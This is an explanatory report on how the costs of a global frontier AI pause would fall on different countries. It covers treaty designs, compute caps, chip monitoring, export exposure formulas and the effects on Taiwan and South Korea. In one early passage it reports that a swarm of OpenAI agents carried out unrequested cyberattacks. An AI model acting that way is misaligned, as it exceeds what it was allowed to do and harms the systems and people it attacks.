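# How the costs of a global frontier AI pause would fall on different countries

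## What would a global frontier AI pause stop, and who would feel it?

In a global frontier AI pause, states would agree to stop training AI systems beyond a stated limit, either for a fixed period or until they decide to lift the pause. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The leading ones now come from four US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Chinese developers are some months behind. No such agreement exists. Campaigners have asked for one since 2023, and in the second half of 2026 the heads of the leading companies began asking for slower development.

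The costs of a pause would depend on which part of AI work it stops. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both use compute, which is computing power, mostly from specialized chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A company trains each model once and may then run it for years. Under a ban on training alone, a country would therefore keep its income from finished models for a while, but income that depends on the next model would be at risk immediately.

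### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the petition's title in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears, The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges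 AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

None of this was a call for a pause. In a second essay on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic did delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

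A week later, on December 6, Amodei went further, writing on X that the US industry should not pause alone and that a global pause would have to include China, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but wrote that "we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the freeze would have to be verifiable. Amodei's new position conflicts less with his old one than it seems to. One of his November objections was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a pause that verifiably binds China would remove much of that objection. It would not address his other objection, that a pause delays great benefits. He still thought a looser outcome was more realistic, in which democracies restrain China through security and export measures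 and China limits its own AI for fear of what it could do to Communist Party rule.

### Four designs

"Pause" can mean different things, the simplest being a halt to large training runs. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed a treaty for all UN members that would bar training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, unless their makers could guarantee safety. A system would count as more powerful if it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, had more than 10¹² parameters, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis, would be exempt. An international agency would approve new deployments, but the proposal has no clause withdrawing models already in use. Today's products are already more powerful than GPT-4, so the same limit adopted now would let companies keep running them but not train replacements.

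A compute cap limits only how much computation a training run can use. Runs below the cap stay legal, and so do running existing models, designing faster chips and looking for better training methods. Better methods would let AI capabilities keep improving under the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would achieve after two years what would have taken 9 times as much computation at the start, and after four years what would have taken 81 times as much. A cap alone therefore slows progress without stopping it, and costs the industry less than a complete halt would. A single worldwide cap also lets lagging countries catch up, whereas a freeze in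 place would hold each country at the level it has reached.

The wider halt would limit AI research, chip production or both, to close the loophole left by a narrower pause. In its harshest forms, governments would ban all new AI chips or destroy the existing ones. Running an old model would still be legal, but the hardware would wear out or be destroyed. Scher and colleagues considered both measures but chose to let monitored chips keep working because they are valuable in permitted uses.

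A negotiated slowdown leaves nearly everything legal. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that each company give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. His November essay also proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and setting speed limits on AI that improves itself. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) puts the proposed legal restriction at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted on its own. Under rules like these, existing models keep running, new ones arrive later, and chip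 makers keep most of their customers.

### The November 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed text for a wider halt is the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous if built with present methods. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades. They describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses.

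| Limit | What it covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Any training run | Smaller runs need no approval; larger ones need advance reporting and written consent from US and Chinese inspectors |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of models that predate the agreement | Ban on anything larger |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Any training run | Ban on anything larger, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
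| 16 H100-equivalents | Linked AI chips | Larger clusters must sit in declared, monitored facilities |

An H100 is a data-center chip from the US company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chip limit reinforces the training limits, because someone with a small unmonitored cluster could do modest work but would need a very long time for a forbidden run. At a realistic pace, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

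Between 50 and 100 existing models had passed the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that year, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running these models but could not improve them much, because training them further would count toward the 10²³ FLOP limit.

Running the old models would also depend on inspection. Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared sites, where inspectors, cameras and power measurements would check what the chips were doing. One check is to require slow cabling, which can confine a cluster to inference because training, with 2025 methods, needs much faster links between chips. If inspectors could not get enough assurance about what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

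The research limits cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered chips, and advances in AI chip manufacturing and efficiency. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, stays legal. To enforce the ban, the authors suggest interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors inside high-risk organizations. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

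Chip factories would stay open but would be monitored. The monitoring would track each AI chip from fabrication to installation and would also cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory placed beside AI processors. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China, as the first members of an Executive Council, could also cap annual output at a level that leaves room to replace aging chips and for "modest expansion".

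The draft's controls fall mainly on training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that a pause would have to control inference too once AI could substantially automate AI development. Their judgment about existing models looks weaker a year later, because Amodei has named AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as the main cause of faster progress. A pause negotiated now would probably need tighter rules on how people use existing models than the draft contains, and those rules would spread the cost to countries that only rent AI.

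### Five channels of cost

A pause can hurt a country through five channels, and most countries are exposed to some far more than others.

Lost hardware sales would be the earliest cost. Training companies are among the largest buyers of AI chips, and those chips depend on a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A slowdown might barely reduce these suppliers' orders. An output cap like the one in the draft would turn a fast-growing market into one closer to replacement demand alone, though replacement sales would still be valuable because AI chips typically last only a few years.

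A pause would also reduce investment in the countries where data centers are built, wherever the chips come from. Builders, power suppliers and equipment installers lose work when a company cancels a site. Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5 percent of US GDP in 2027. Some of this spending would continue because inference also needs data centers, but much of the planned growth depends on the expectation of more capable models.

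Share prices can move before any treaty exists. AI stocks fell in the days after the September statements, though the companies had not yet acted. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in November in what Ortutay describes as the largest initial public offering on record, and the buyers were presumably paying for future models as well as existing ones. Shareholders, pension funds and state investment funds bear these losses, often in countries that build no AI. The losses also overlap with those from the other channels. A chip maker's share price falls because investors expect lower sales, so adding its lost market value to its lost sales counts some of the damage twice.

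The delay in productivity gains is harder to see, and it affects nearly everyone. Suppose that later AI systems would permanently raise a country's income by 1 percent. A two-year pause that delays this gain by two years costs the country about 2 percent of one year's income, and a twenty-year halt costs about 20 percent. These figures are invented, and they leave out discounting and any growth in the gain. Some delays also cause harm that income figures don't measure. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, patients would die during a pause because cures were delayed.

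The last channel is strategic position, meaning what a country can do to others or stop others from doing to it. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which they put at about six months over the nearest Chinese company. Other countries would depend on the United States and China, which would each hold a veto on the Executive Council. A country that stayed outside the agreement could expect members to refuse it AI chips and chip-making equipment. For a small country with no AI developers, this dependence could be the greatest harm from a pause, though it would not appear in trade figures.

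### Gross and net cost

Added up without double counting, the five channels give the gross cost. The net cost subtracts the harm that the pause prevents. For a country i, a simple version is:

net costᵢ = Lᵢ − Δp × Dᵢ

A country comes out ahead from a pause if Δp × D is greater than L, where L is its gross loss, Δp is the amount by which the pause lowers the probability of a disaster, and D is the damage the disaster would do to that country. In a hypothetical case, a pause costs one country 2 percent of a year's income and another 8 percent. It also lowers the probability of a disaster by ten percentage points for both. If the disaster would cost either country half a year's income, that reduction in risk is worth 5 percent of a year's income to each. The first country comes out 3 percent ahead and the second 3 percent behind.

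The answer is very sensitive to D. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10 percent chance of human extinction, which makes almost any economic loss look small. They also count lesser harms that a halt could reduce, including mass unemployment, misuse by criminals and conflict between states. Amodei's nearer-term worry is that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A country heavily invested in AI hardware might still lose more from a long pause than its share of that damage. The draft also lists harms that a pause could cause: tools for monitoring chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, and inspections could leak secrets. These should be counted against a pause, even if nobody has a good way to put a dollar value on them.

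Δp depends on how people use the time. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues doubt that even five years would be enough. If they are right, a short pause would cause much of the disruption and prevent less of the harm, while a long one would raise the cost of delayed productivity gains in every country that hopes to use later systems.

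## How can a country's exposure to a pause be measured?

A country's exposure to a pause is the share of its income, wealth or expected growth that depends on frontier AI continuing to advance. Official statistics do not include this figure, so researchers have to infer it from trade records, estimates of how AI companies use their chips, and guesses about what a pause would forbid. Lost hardware sales are the easiest part to estimate, because customs offices already record exports.

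### A first estimate from exports

A rough formula for the income that a country would lose each year through hardware is:

L = x · v · f · d

Here x is the country's exports of AI hardware divided by its GDP, and v is the domestic value-added share of those exports, meaning the part of the export price that people and companies in the country earn after paying for imported inputs. The share of world hardware demand that comes from frontier development is f, and d is the share of that frontier demand that the pause removes.

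In an invented country, AI hardware exports equal 30 percent of GDP, and half the value of those exports is added domestically. Frontier development accounts for 40 percent of world demand for the hardware, and a pause removes 70 percent of that frontier demand. The loss is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.042, or 4.2 percent of GDP a year, which is about the size of a severe recession. If the pause removes only 20 percent of frontier demand, as it might under a negotiated slowdown, the loss is 1.2 percent. The wording of the agreement can therefore matter as much as the structure of the economy.

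The half of the export price that leaves the country is income for suppliers elsewhere, which economists call value-added spillovers. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) charts the spillovers from Korean and Taiwanese technology exports. The Bank for International Settlements' *Progress and peril* describes how AI demand reaches the rest of Asia through the same kind of supply chain, from semiconductors to data storage.

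A small country that supplies a chip exporter can be as exposed as the exporter itself. Suppose a neighbor has a tenth of the invented country's GDP, supplies a tenth of that country's imported inputs, and keeps all the proceeds as income. Those sales equal 15 percent of the neighbor's GDP. If they fall by the same percentage as chip exports, the neighbor also loses 4.2 percent of its GDP, though its own customs records may show no AI chips.

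### How much compute goes to frontier development?

The term f is hard to estimate because AI companies rarely publish how they use their chips. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. Research and training had a larger share in 2024. At Anthropic, research and training took most of the 2025 compute budget, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

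Frontier AI companies use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta probably had less than half. If all five split their compute between frontier development and other uses as OpenAI did, their frontier development used less than a quarter of the world total. Chinese and smaller developers would add to that share.

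For chip sales, however, the share of new purchases matters more than the share of existing chips, and the leading developers have been buying faster than everyone else. OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 386,000 H100 chips to 1.74 million during 2025. This makes f higher than the share of existing chips would suggest. Futurum (2026), a consultancy, puts training at 41.4 percent of 2025 spending on "AI platforms" infrastructure, down from 73.9 percent in 2022. That is weak support for the 40 percent in the invented case, because Futurum's figures must leave out much of the industry. Its worldwide training market came to $16.3 billion, which is what OpenAI alone reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. A range of 20 to 40 percent seems reasonable for 2025, which puts the invented case at the top of the range.

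The answer also depends on what counts as development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and that only about 10 percent of this went to the final training runs behind its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A treaty that banned only large final runs would directly stop about a tenth of the spending, so d could be as low as 10 percent if the company kept experimenting at the same rate. But the company would probably cut back on experiments, which would raise d, because many of them prepare for the next large run. Inference and frontier development also overlap more than they used to. When an AI agent writes code for its own successor, the chips running it are doing both.

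### Why chip sales can fall faster than chip use

Companies buy chips to enlarge their stock and to replace the ones that wear out. Suppose the world has 100 chips, the stock doubles every year, and a fifth of the existing chips need replacing each year. Companies then buy 100 + 20 = 120 chips. If growth stops, they still run 100 chips but buy only 20. Sales are 83 percent lower than they would have been, even though use has not fallen. They are also two thirds lower than the year before, when the stock grew from 50 to 100 and companies bought 60 chips.

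Faster growth makes the drop steeper. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, purchases on a stock of 100 would be 160 + 20 = 180, and a halt to growth would cut them by 89 percent. (Capacity measures computing power, so the drop in dollars could differ.)

A halt to training would also leave chips idle, and their owners could switch many of them to inference. Suppose 40 of the 100 chips do frontier development and 60 do inference. The table compares one year's purchases under different assumptions, and in each case a fifth of all chips wear out. The last column applies the fall in purchases to the invented country, whose domestic earnings from AI hardware are 15 percent of GDP.

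| What happens during the year | Chips in use at the end | Chips bought | Loss to the invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause; both uses double | 200 | 120 | None |
| Both uses stay at their present level | 100 | 20 | 12.5% of GDP |
| Development stops, inference doubles, idle chips stay locked away | 120 | 72 | 6% of GDP |
| Development stops, inference doubles, idle chips move to inference | 120 | 40 | 10% of GDP |
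| Development stops, inference grows by a third, idle chips move to inference | 80 | 0 | 15% of GDP |

When inference doubles, reusing the idle chips raises the exporter's loss from 6 to 10 percent of GDP, because chip makers lose inference orders as well as training orders. The simple formula understates this loss because it caps the fall in demand at f, which is 40 percent here, while purchases fall by two thirds. For the first year of a pause, a direct estimate of how far purchases would fall is safer than f · d.

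The extra loss does not last. If inference doubles again in the second year, the world needs 240 chips, 96 of the old ones survive, and companies buy 144. Without the pause they would have bought 240, so the shortfall is back to 40 percent. Chip exporters would therefore prefer a treaty that seals or destroys idle training chips, while AI users would prefer one that lets companies reuse them. Reuse would depend on whether inspectors could check the chips.

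Because the formula holds v fixed, it also misses how much a fall in prices can reduce an exporter's income. IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026) reports an IMF finding that AI hardware trade had risen "exponentially" as a share of world GDP, driven by higher prices rather than larger volumes. Prices that rose because of a shortage can fall when supply exceeds demand. Suppose a product sells for $100 and contains $50 of imported inputs. If the price drops to $80 and the inputs still cost $50, domestic value added falls from $50 to $30. A 20 percent price cut has then removed 40 percent of the exporter's income on each product it still sells.

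### AI in the IMF's trade figures

The IMF's October figures show how much of the world economy these sums could affect. AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) reports that global trade grew by 8.3 percent between 2023 and 2025, and that the IMF's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, said growth would have been closer to 4.6 percent without AI-related products. Those products therefore accounted for a little under half of the growth in trade. They made up a much smaller share of trade itself, and the figure is not a forecast of how much trade would shrink under a pause.

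Demand for AI computing hardware is very concentrated. IANS reports that the United States and China took more than 75 percent of net imports in 2025, while Taiwan and South Korea supplied 62 percent of the net trade. (Net figures subtract what a country sells from what it buys, so they largely exclude goods that only pass through an assembly hub.) Decisions in the United States and China could therefore determine most of d for everyone who sells to them, including exporters that never signed the agreement. Data centers are somewhat more spread out, with 57 percent of those built since 2024 in the same two countries, so a good deal of construction work is at risk elsewhere.

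The gains from the boom have also been narrow. Thirty-two economies now account for 95 percent of global growth, compared with 54 in the April forecast, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Part of that change comes from the energy shock caused by the war in the Middle East rather than from AI.

### The IMF's AI downturn scenario

Box 1.2 of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* sets out risks to the main forecast, including a collapse of the AI boom. In that scenario, investors lose confidence because AI falls short of expectations or AI companies earn much less than hoped. US investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens, according to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. The IMF also modeled a boom in productivity, and a case in which AI succeeds but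 shortages of chips and other supplies first raise inflation and interest rates. It did not present any of the three scenarios as a forecast or say which was more likely.

Press reports differ on the size of the downturn. AFP reports a fall in global GDP of 0.4 percent by 2028, while 凤凰网 reports a fall in global growth of up to 1.3 percentage points in 2028. *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济，宏观政策“救市”空间严重受限* (葛, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives maximum falls by 2028 of 0.4 for GDP, 1.3 for investment and 0.6 for consumption, which drops because people spend less when their share portfolios shrink. 凤凰网 therefore very probably mistook the fall in investment for a fall in growth.

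Arithmetic supports this reading. If growth in 2028 were 1.3 points lower and GDP ended that year only 0.4 percent below its expected level, GDP in 2027 would have to be about 0.9 percent above its expected level, which would be strange in a crash. The IMF's chart of the scenarios' effects on the "Level of GDP" also matches the 0.4 percent. This means the world would produce 0.4 percent less in 2028 than it otherwise would, not that growth would be 0.4 points lower every year. An older IMF scenario, which Financial News (2026) covered in January, happens to contain the same number, but as a cut to growth in 2026 alone.

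The IMF's warnings about individual regions concern share prices more than income. The IMF reports that Asia's advanced stock markets move most closely with AI shares and could suffer the most, while the euro area, Britain and most emerging markets are less sensitive. A ranking by lost income might look different, and the world average is little help in estimating either ranking. For example, a country with 1 percent of world output could lose 4.2 percent of its GDP and add only 0.04 percentage points to the global loss.

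### An investor panic and an agreed pause

The 0.4 percent is an estimate for a panic, and a pause could cost more or less. A panic begins when people decide that AI will earn less than they thought, and debt then makes the losses worse. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, reviewed 14 deals since 2023 in which AI firms finance one another. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. For example, a cloud company might invest in an AI developer that has agreed to rent computers from it. If the developer gets into trouble, the cloud company's investment, its expected sales, and the debt that depends on them all lose value together.

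An agreed pause would be gentler than a panic but could last much longer. People could still believe that AI is extremely valuable. Customers would keep paying for existing models, and the owners of the best ones would face no better rival until the pause ended. Governments could also announce the limits early, phase them in and arrange help for chip makers before the first orders disappeared. After a panic, somebody buys the chips and buildings cheaply, and training resumes when confidence returns. A treaty would block that recovery for as long as it stayed in force, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades.

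A badly handled pause could also cause a panic. AI developers have promised to pay for capacity they expected to use partly for training, and lenders might not wait to find out which promises the developers would keep. Governments would have little room to respond. According to 葛, Vamvakidis said at the IMF's press conference that public budgets have almost no slack and that central banks would keep fighting inflation unless prices began to fall.

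A pause might also prevent some panics. *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, by the IMF's managing director (Georgieva 2026), lists frightening incidents with frontier models and major cyberattacks among the events that could destroy confidence in AI. If a pause made such incidents less likely, part of the 0.4 percent would count as harm avoided, not as a cost of the pause.

### What trade data miss

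A country that exports no hardware can still lose money if its residents own foreign AI shares. Georgieva warns that losses from an AI crash could spread around the world because investors hold so many AI assets across borders. 葛 reports that investors greatly increased their holdings of the US AI giants between 2022 and 2026, even in regions whose own stock markets barely follow AI shares. Suppose a country's residents own foreign AI shares worth 20 percent of GDP and the price falls by 30 percent. They lose wealth equal to 6 percent of GDP. This is a one-time loss of wealth, so it can't simply be added to a yearly loss of income. If households cut their yearly spending by 4 cents for every dollar of wealth they lose, spending falls by about 0.24 percent of GDP a year.

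L already includes lost tax revenue, because taxes come out of domestic value added, so adding it separately would count it twice. The loss still matters to a finance ministry. If the invented country's government collects a quarter of the lost 4.2 percent, its revenue falls by about 1 percent of GDP just as workers and companies start asking for help.

Future productivity may be the largest omission. Georgieva writes that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade, which would leave world income roughly 5 percent higher at the end. If a pause delayed that whole path by two years, the total cost would be about 10 percent of one year's income. But companies have barely begun to use existing models, and Georgieva stresses that firms and workers need time to adapt. If half of the expected gain came from those models, the delay would cost about 5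 percent of one year's income.

These estimates could be far off. The IMF's January scenario put the medium-term boost at 0.1 to 0.8 points a year. Kose and Stamm (2026), in the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects*, trace much of the disagreement to assumptions, such as whether AI raises productivity once or keeps raising its growth. They add that most studies cover the United States and other rich countries, which leaves poorer countries' losses especially uncertain. The IMF's main forecast assumes no extra productivity growth from AI adoption, according to MarketWatch's *The global economy is starting to look K-shaped* (2026), so measuring a pause against it would show no productivity loss.

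Security effects do not fit into the sum, because it can be unclear whether a pause makes a country more or less secure. A pause that leaves a country dependent on other states' AI might also stop a rival from pulling ahead. It seems better to describe these effects separately than to invent a price for them.

### What the AI Preparedness Index can show

Neither of two related IMF measures shows how exposed a country is to a pause. One is the estimate, which Georgieva repeats, that about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and 60 percent in advanced economies, are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could improve, change or eliminate them. Some people in these jobs would be better off if AI stopped advancing.

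The other is the AI Preparedness Index, which scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills and labor-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The October *Outlook* compares these scores with countries' energy mix because the IMF expects long-term growth to depend on both AI adoption and reliable energy. A high score suggests that a country could use new models soon after release, so a delay would hurt it early. In a country with a low score, many firms may lack the connections or skills to use today's models well, so two years without better ones might change little.

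The index does not measure income, and a country that scores twice as high as another would not necessarily lose twice as much. The score leaves out chip exports and foreign shareholdings, so a chip-making country and a tourist economy could have similar scores. High preparedness could even reduce a country's losses, because a well-prepared country can keep finding new uses for existing models during a pause. To turn the scores into losses, a researcher would need to know how much of each country's expected gain depends on models that nobody has trained yet, which the index does not measure.

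## What would the chip-producing economies lose?

Taiwan and South Korea would probably lose a larger share of their income from a pause than most other economies. They sell the hardware for AI systems that nobody has trained yet, so the loss would start with the next round of orders. A mild slowdown might cost each of them less than half a percent of GDP a year, and a strict halt around 5 or 6 percent. If chip orders collapsed in the first year, the loss could be more than twice that. The Netherlands, Japan and Southeast Asia sell into the same supply chain, but the Dutch loss, at least, would be a much smaller share of the economy.

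### One AI server, seven countries

The supply chain for AI servers starts with the machines that make their chips. ASML in the Netherlands builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and, by common industry estimates, about half of the world's chipmaking materials. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix use these machines and materials to make memory in South Korea. They ship much of it to Taiwan, where TSMC combines it with processors that Nvidia designed. Server makers in Taiwan and the United States then assemble the finished chips into modules for data centers, according to a Bank of Korea map of manufacturing supply chains from July 2026.

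Some parts take a longer route, through plants in Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam that package, test or assemble them. *한국 반도체 수출 경로, 중국서 아세안으로 전환…한국은행 보고서* (최, 2026) reports a Bank of Korea finding that 18.6 percent of Korean chips bound for the United States now travel through Southeast Asia and 17 percent through China.

Each country's export figures record the full price of the goods it ships, including the imported parts. A $100 stack of memory therefore appears in South Korea's exports, again in the price of a Taiwanese processor, and perhaps a third time in the price of a server. The domestic value-added share, v, corrects for this repeated counting. The correction matters most for Taiwan, which is near the end of the supply chain and whose exports include a lot of value added in other countries.

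The start of 2026 showed how strongly hardware orders can move these economies. According to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, the IMF found in July that the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand) had beaten its first-quarter growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, annualized. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* reports that the rest of the world fell 0.3 points short. South Korea grew at an annualized 7.5 percent, against a forecast of 1.8 percent, despite an energy crisis that should have hurt a large importer of Middle Eastern fuel. This suggests that a sudden change in orders can outweigh most other influences on these economies, though a forecasting error over one quarter doesn't measure how much they would lose in a pause.

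The loss to Southeast Asia is harder to estimate. The IMF expected Malaysia's economy to grow 4.7 percent in 2026, partly because of its data centers, according to w.media's *Data centers keep steady Malaysia's 2026 GDP* (2026). The IMF raised its forecast for Vietnam to 7.5 percent because of technology exports, Axios reports. It expected only 1.9 percent for Thailand, even after raising that forecast for the same reason, according to Southeast Asia Connect. A country can evidently be a leading exporter of AI hardware and still grow slowly. Assembly plants also tend to keep only a small part of the price of what they ship, so their export totals would exaggerate the loss.

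### How far Taiwan's boom reaches

Taiwan's statistics agency forecast on November 27 that the economy would grow by 13.28 percent in 2026, the fastest rate since 1978, and by 6.51 percent in 2027. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026) reports that the agency also expects goods exports to reach a record $938.6 billion in 2026.

Customs categories do not separate AI servers from laptops or AI processors from phone chips, so AI's share of Taiwan's exports has to be estimated. Taiwan exported about $432 billion of goods in 2023, when the AI boom was beginning. If AI hardware accounts for all the growth since then, it makes up 54 percent of exports today. Other products must have contributed to the growth, which would lower the share, but the 2023 total already included some AI hardware, which would raise it. A range of 40 to 60 percent seems reasonable.

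The gains are much narrower than the headline growth rate suggests. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research finds that AI demand is supporting the makers of chips, advanced packaging and servers, while industries outside AI still face weak demand, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026). The official forecast is for private consumption to grow by 4.74 percent, about a third as fast as GDP. Some of that spending depends on share prices. The statistics agency cited stock-market wealth and a stronger labor market when it raised its consumption forecast in August, Focus Taiwan reports. The Singaporean bank DBS expects the gap between AI industries and the rest of the economy to narrow through 2027, but it also expects domestic demand to depend on support from stock-market wealth, according to FXStreet (2026).

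A pause would therefore hurt many Taiwanese households through their savings, dividends and bonuses before anyone lost a job. Industries that gained little from the boom have less to lose directly, but they would also be poorly placed to hire engineers whom the chip industry no longer needed.

Taiwan would also lose investment, which the export formula leaves out. The agency expects private fixed investment to grow 14.9 percent this year as suppliers of chips, packaging, memory and equipment add capacity. A supplier whose orders stop growing has little reason to finish a new plant, so builders and equipment installers could lose work while existing plants are still busy.

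### South Korea's dependence on a few US buyers

South Korea exported $121.64 billion of goods in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Semiconductors made up $62.98 billion, or 51.8 percent of the total, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Computers, a category that includes the storage drives used in data centers, added $7.13 billion.

South Korea's AI-related exports depend more on US buyers than the figures by destination suggest. A Bank of Korea study published on November 30 found that China's share of these exports fell from 33.3 percent in 2023 to 26.8 percent in the year to June 2026, while Taiwan's share rose from 8 to 14.8 percent and the US share from 9.8 to 15.8 percent. But much of the high-bandwidth memory that goes to Taiwan ends up in the United States, as Im (2026) explains in *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants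 deepens*. SK hynix's two main Korean sites sent 50 percent of their memory exports to Taiwan and 41 percent to China and Hong Kong over the past year, yet the United States accounted for 69 percent of the company's revenue last year.

South Korea's export growth is also concentrated in a few products. Four kinds of memory product supplied about 77 percent of the increase in its total exports between 2023 and the year to June 2026, according to the same study, as reported in The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). Five US companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) account for 75 percent of the world's AI investment this year, according to IntelliNews' *Bank of Korea flags semiconductor inflation risks* (2026). Much of South Korea's loss would therefore depend on US government decisions.

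Money from the chip boom has only partly spread through the Korean economy. The central bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, acknowledged in November that household spending had yet to benefit fully (Lee, 2026, *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*). Private banks doubt that it soon will. Nomura forecasts growth of 2.9 percent in 2027 and Barclays 3.4 percent, against the central bank's 4.1 percent. Lee (2026, *Global banks split on Korea's 2027 growth outlook*) attributes the difference to disagreement over how much of the boom will reach households and other industries. If the money has stayed with chip makers, their shareholders and the tax office, they would be the first to lose it in a pause.

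Some Koreans have begun to spend as though the boom will last. In the last week of August, apartment prices rose by 0.65 percent in the Yeongtong district of Suwon, one of the country's technology hubs, more than three times the average rise in the surrounding province. Housing-related loans nationwide grew by about $2.9 billion a month from January to August, IntelliNews reports. A pause would do more damage after several more years of such borrowing than it would now.

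### Memory prices and memory volumes

South Korea's chip earnings have risen mainly because memory prices have risen. In May the Bank of Korea considered a scenario in which the volume of chip exports grew by around 25 percent this year, according to Asia Business Daily's *If Semiconductor Export Volume Rises Over 20%, Growth Above 3% Possible*. The value of chip exports was 265 percent higher in November than a year before. If volume was up by 25 percent, the average price must have been about 2.9 times as high (3.65 / 1.25). Exports as a whole show the same pattern, having doubled in value in the year to November, whereas the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state-run think tank, expected their volume to grow by only 8.7 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *KDI raises Korea's 2026 growth outlook to 3.2% amid AI boom* (2026).

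The shortage extends well beyond AI chips. Manufacturers have moved production to high-bandwidth memory, which leaves less capacity for ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026) reports that the contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November.

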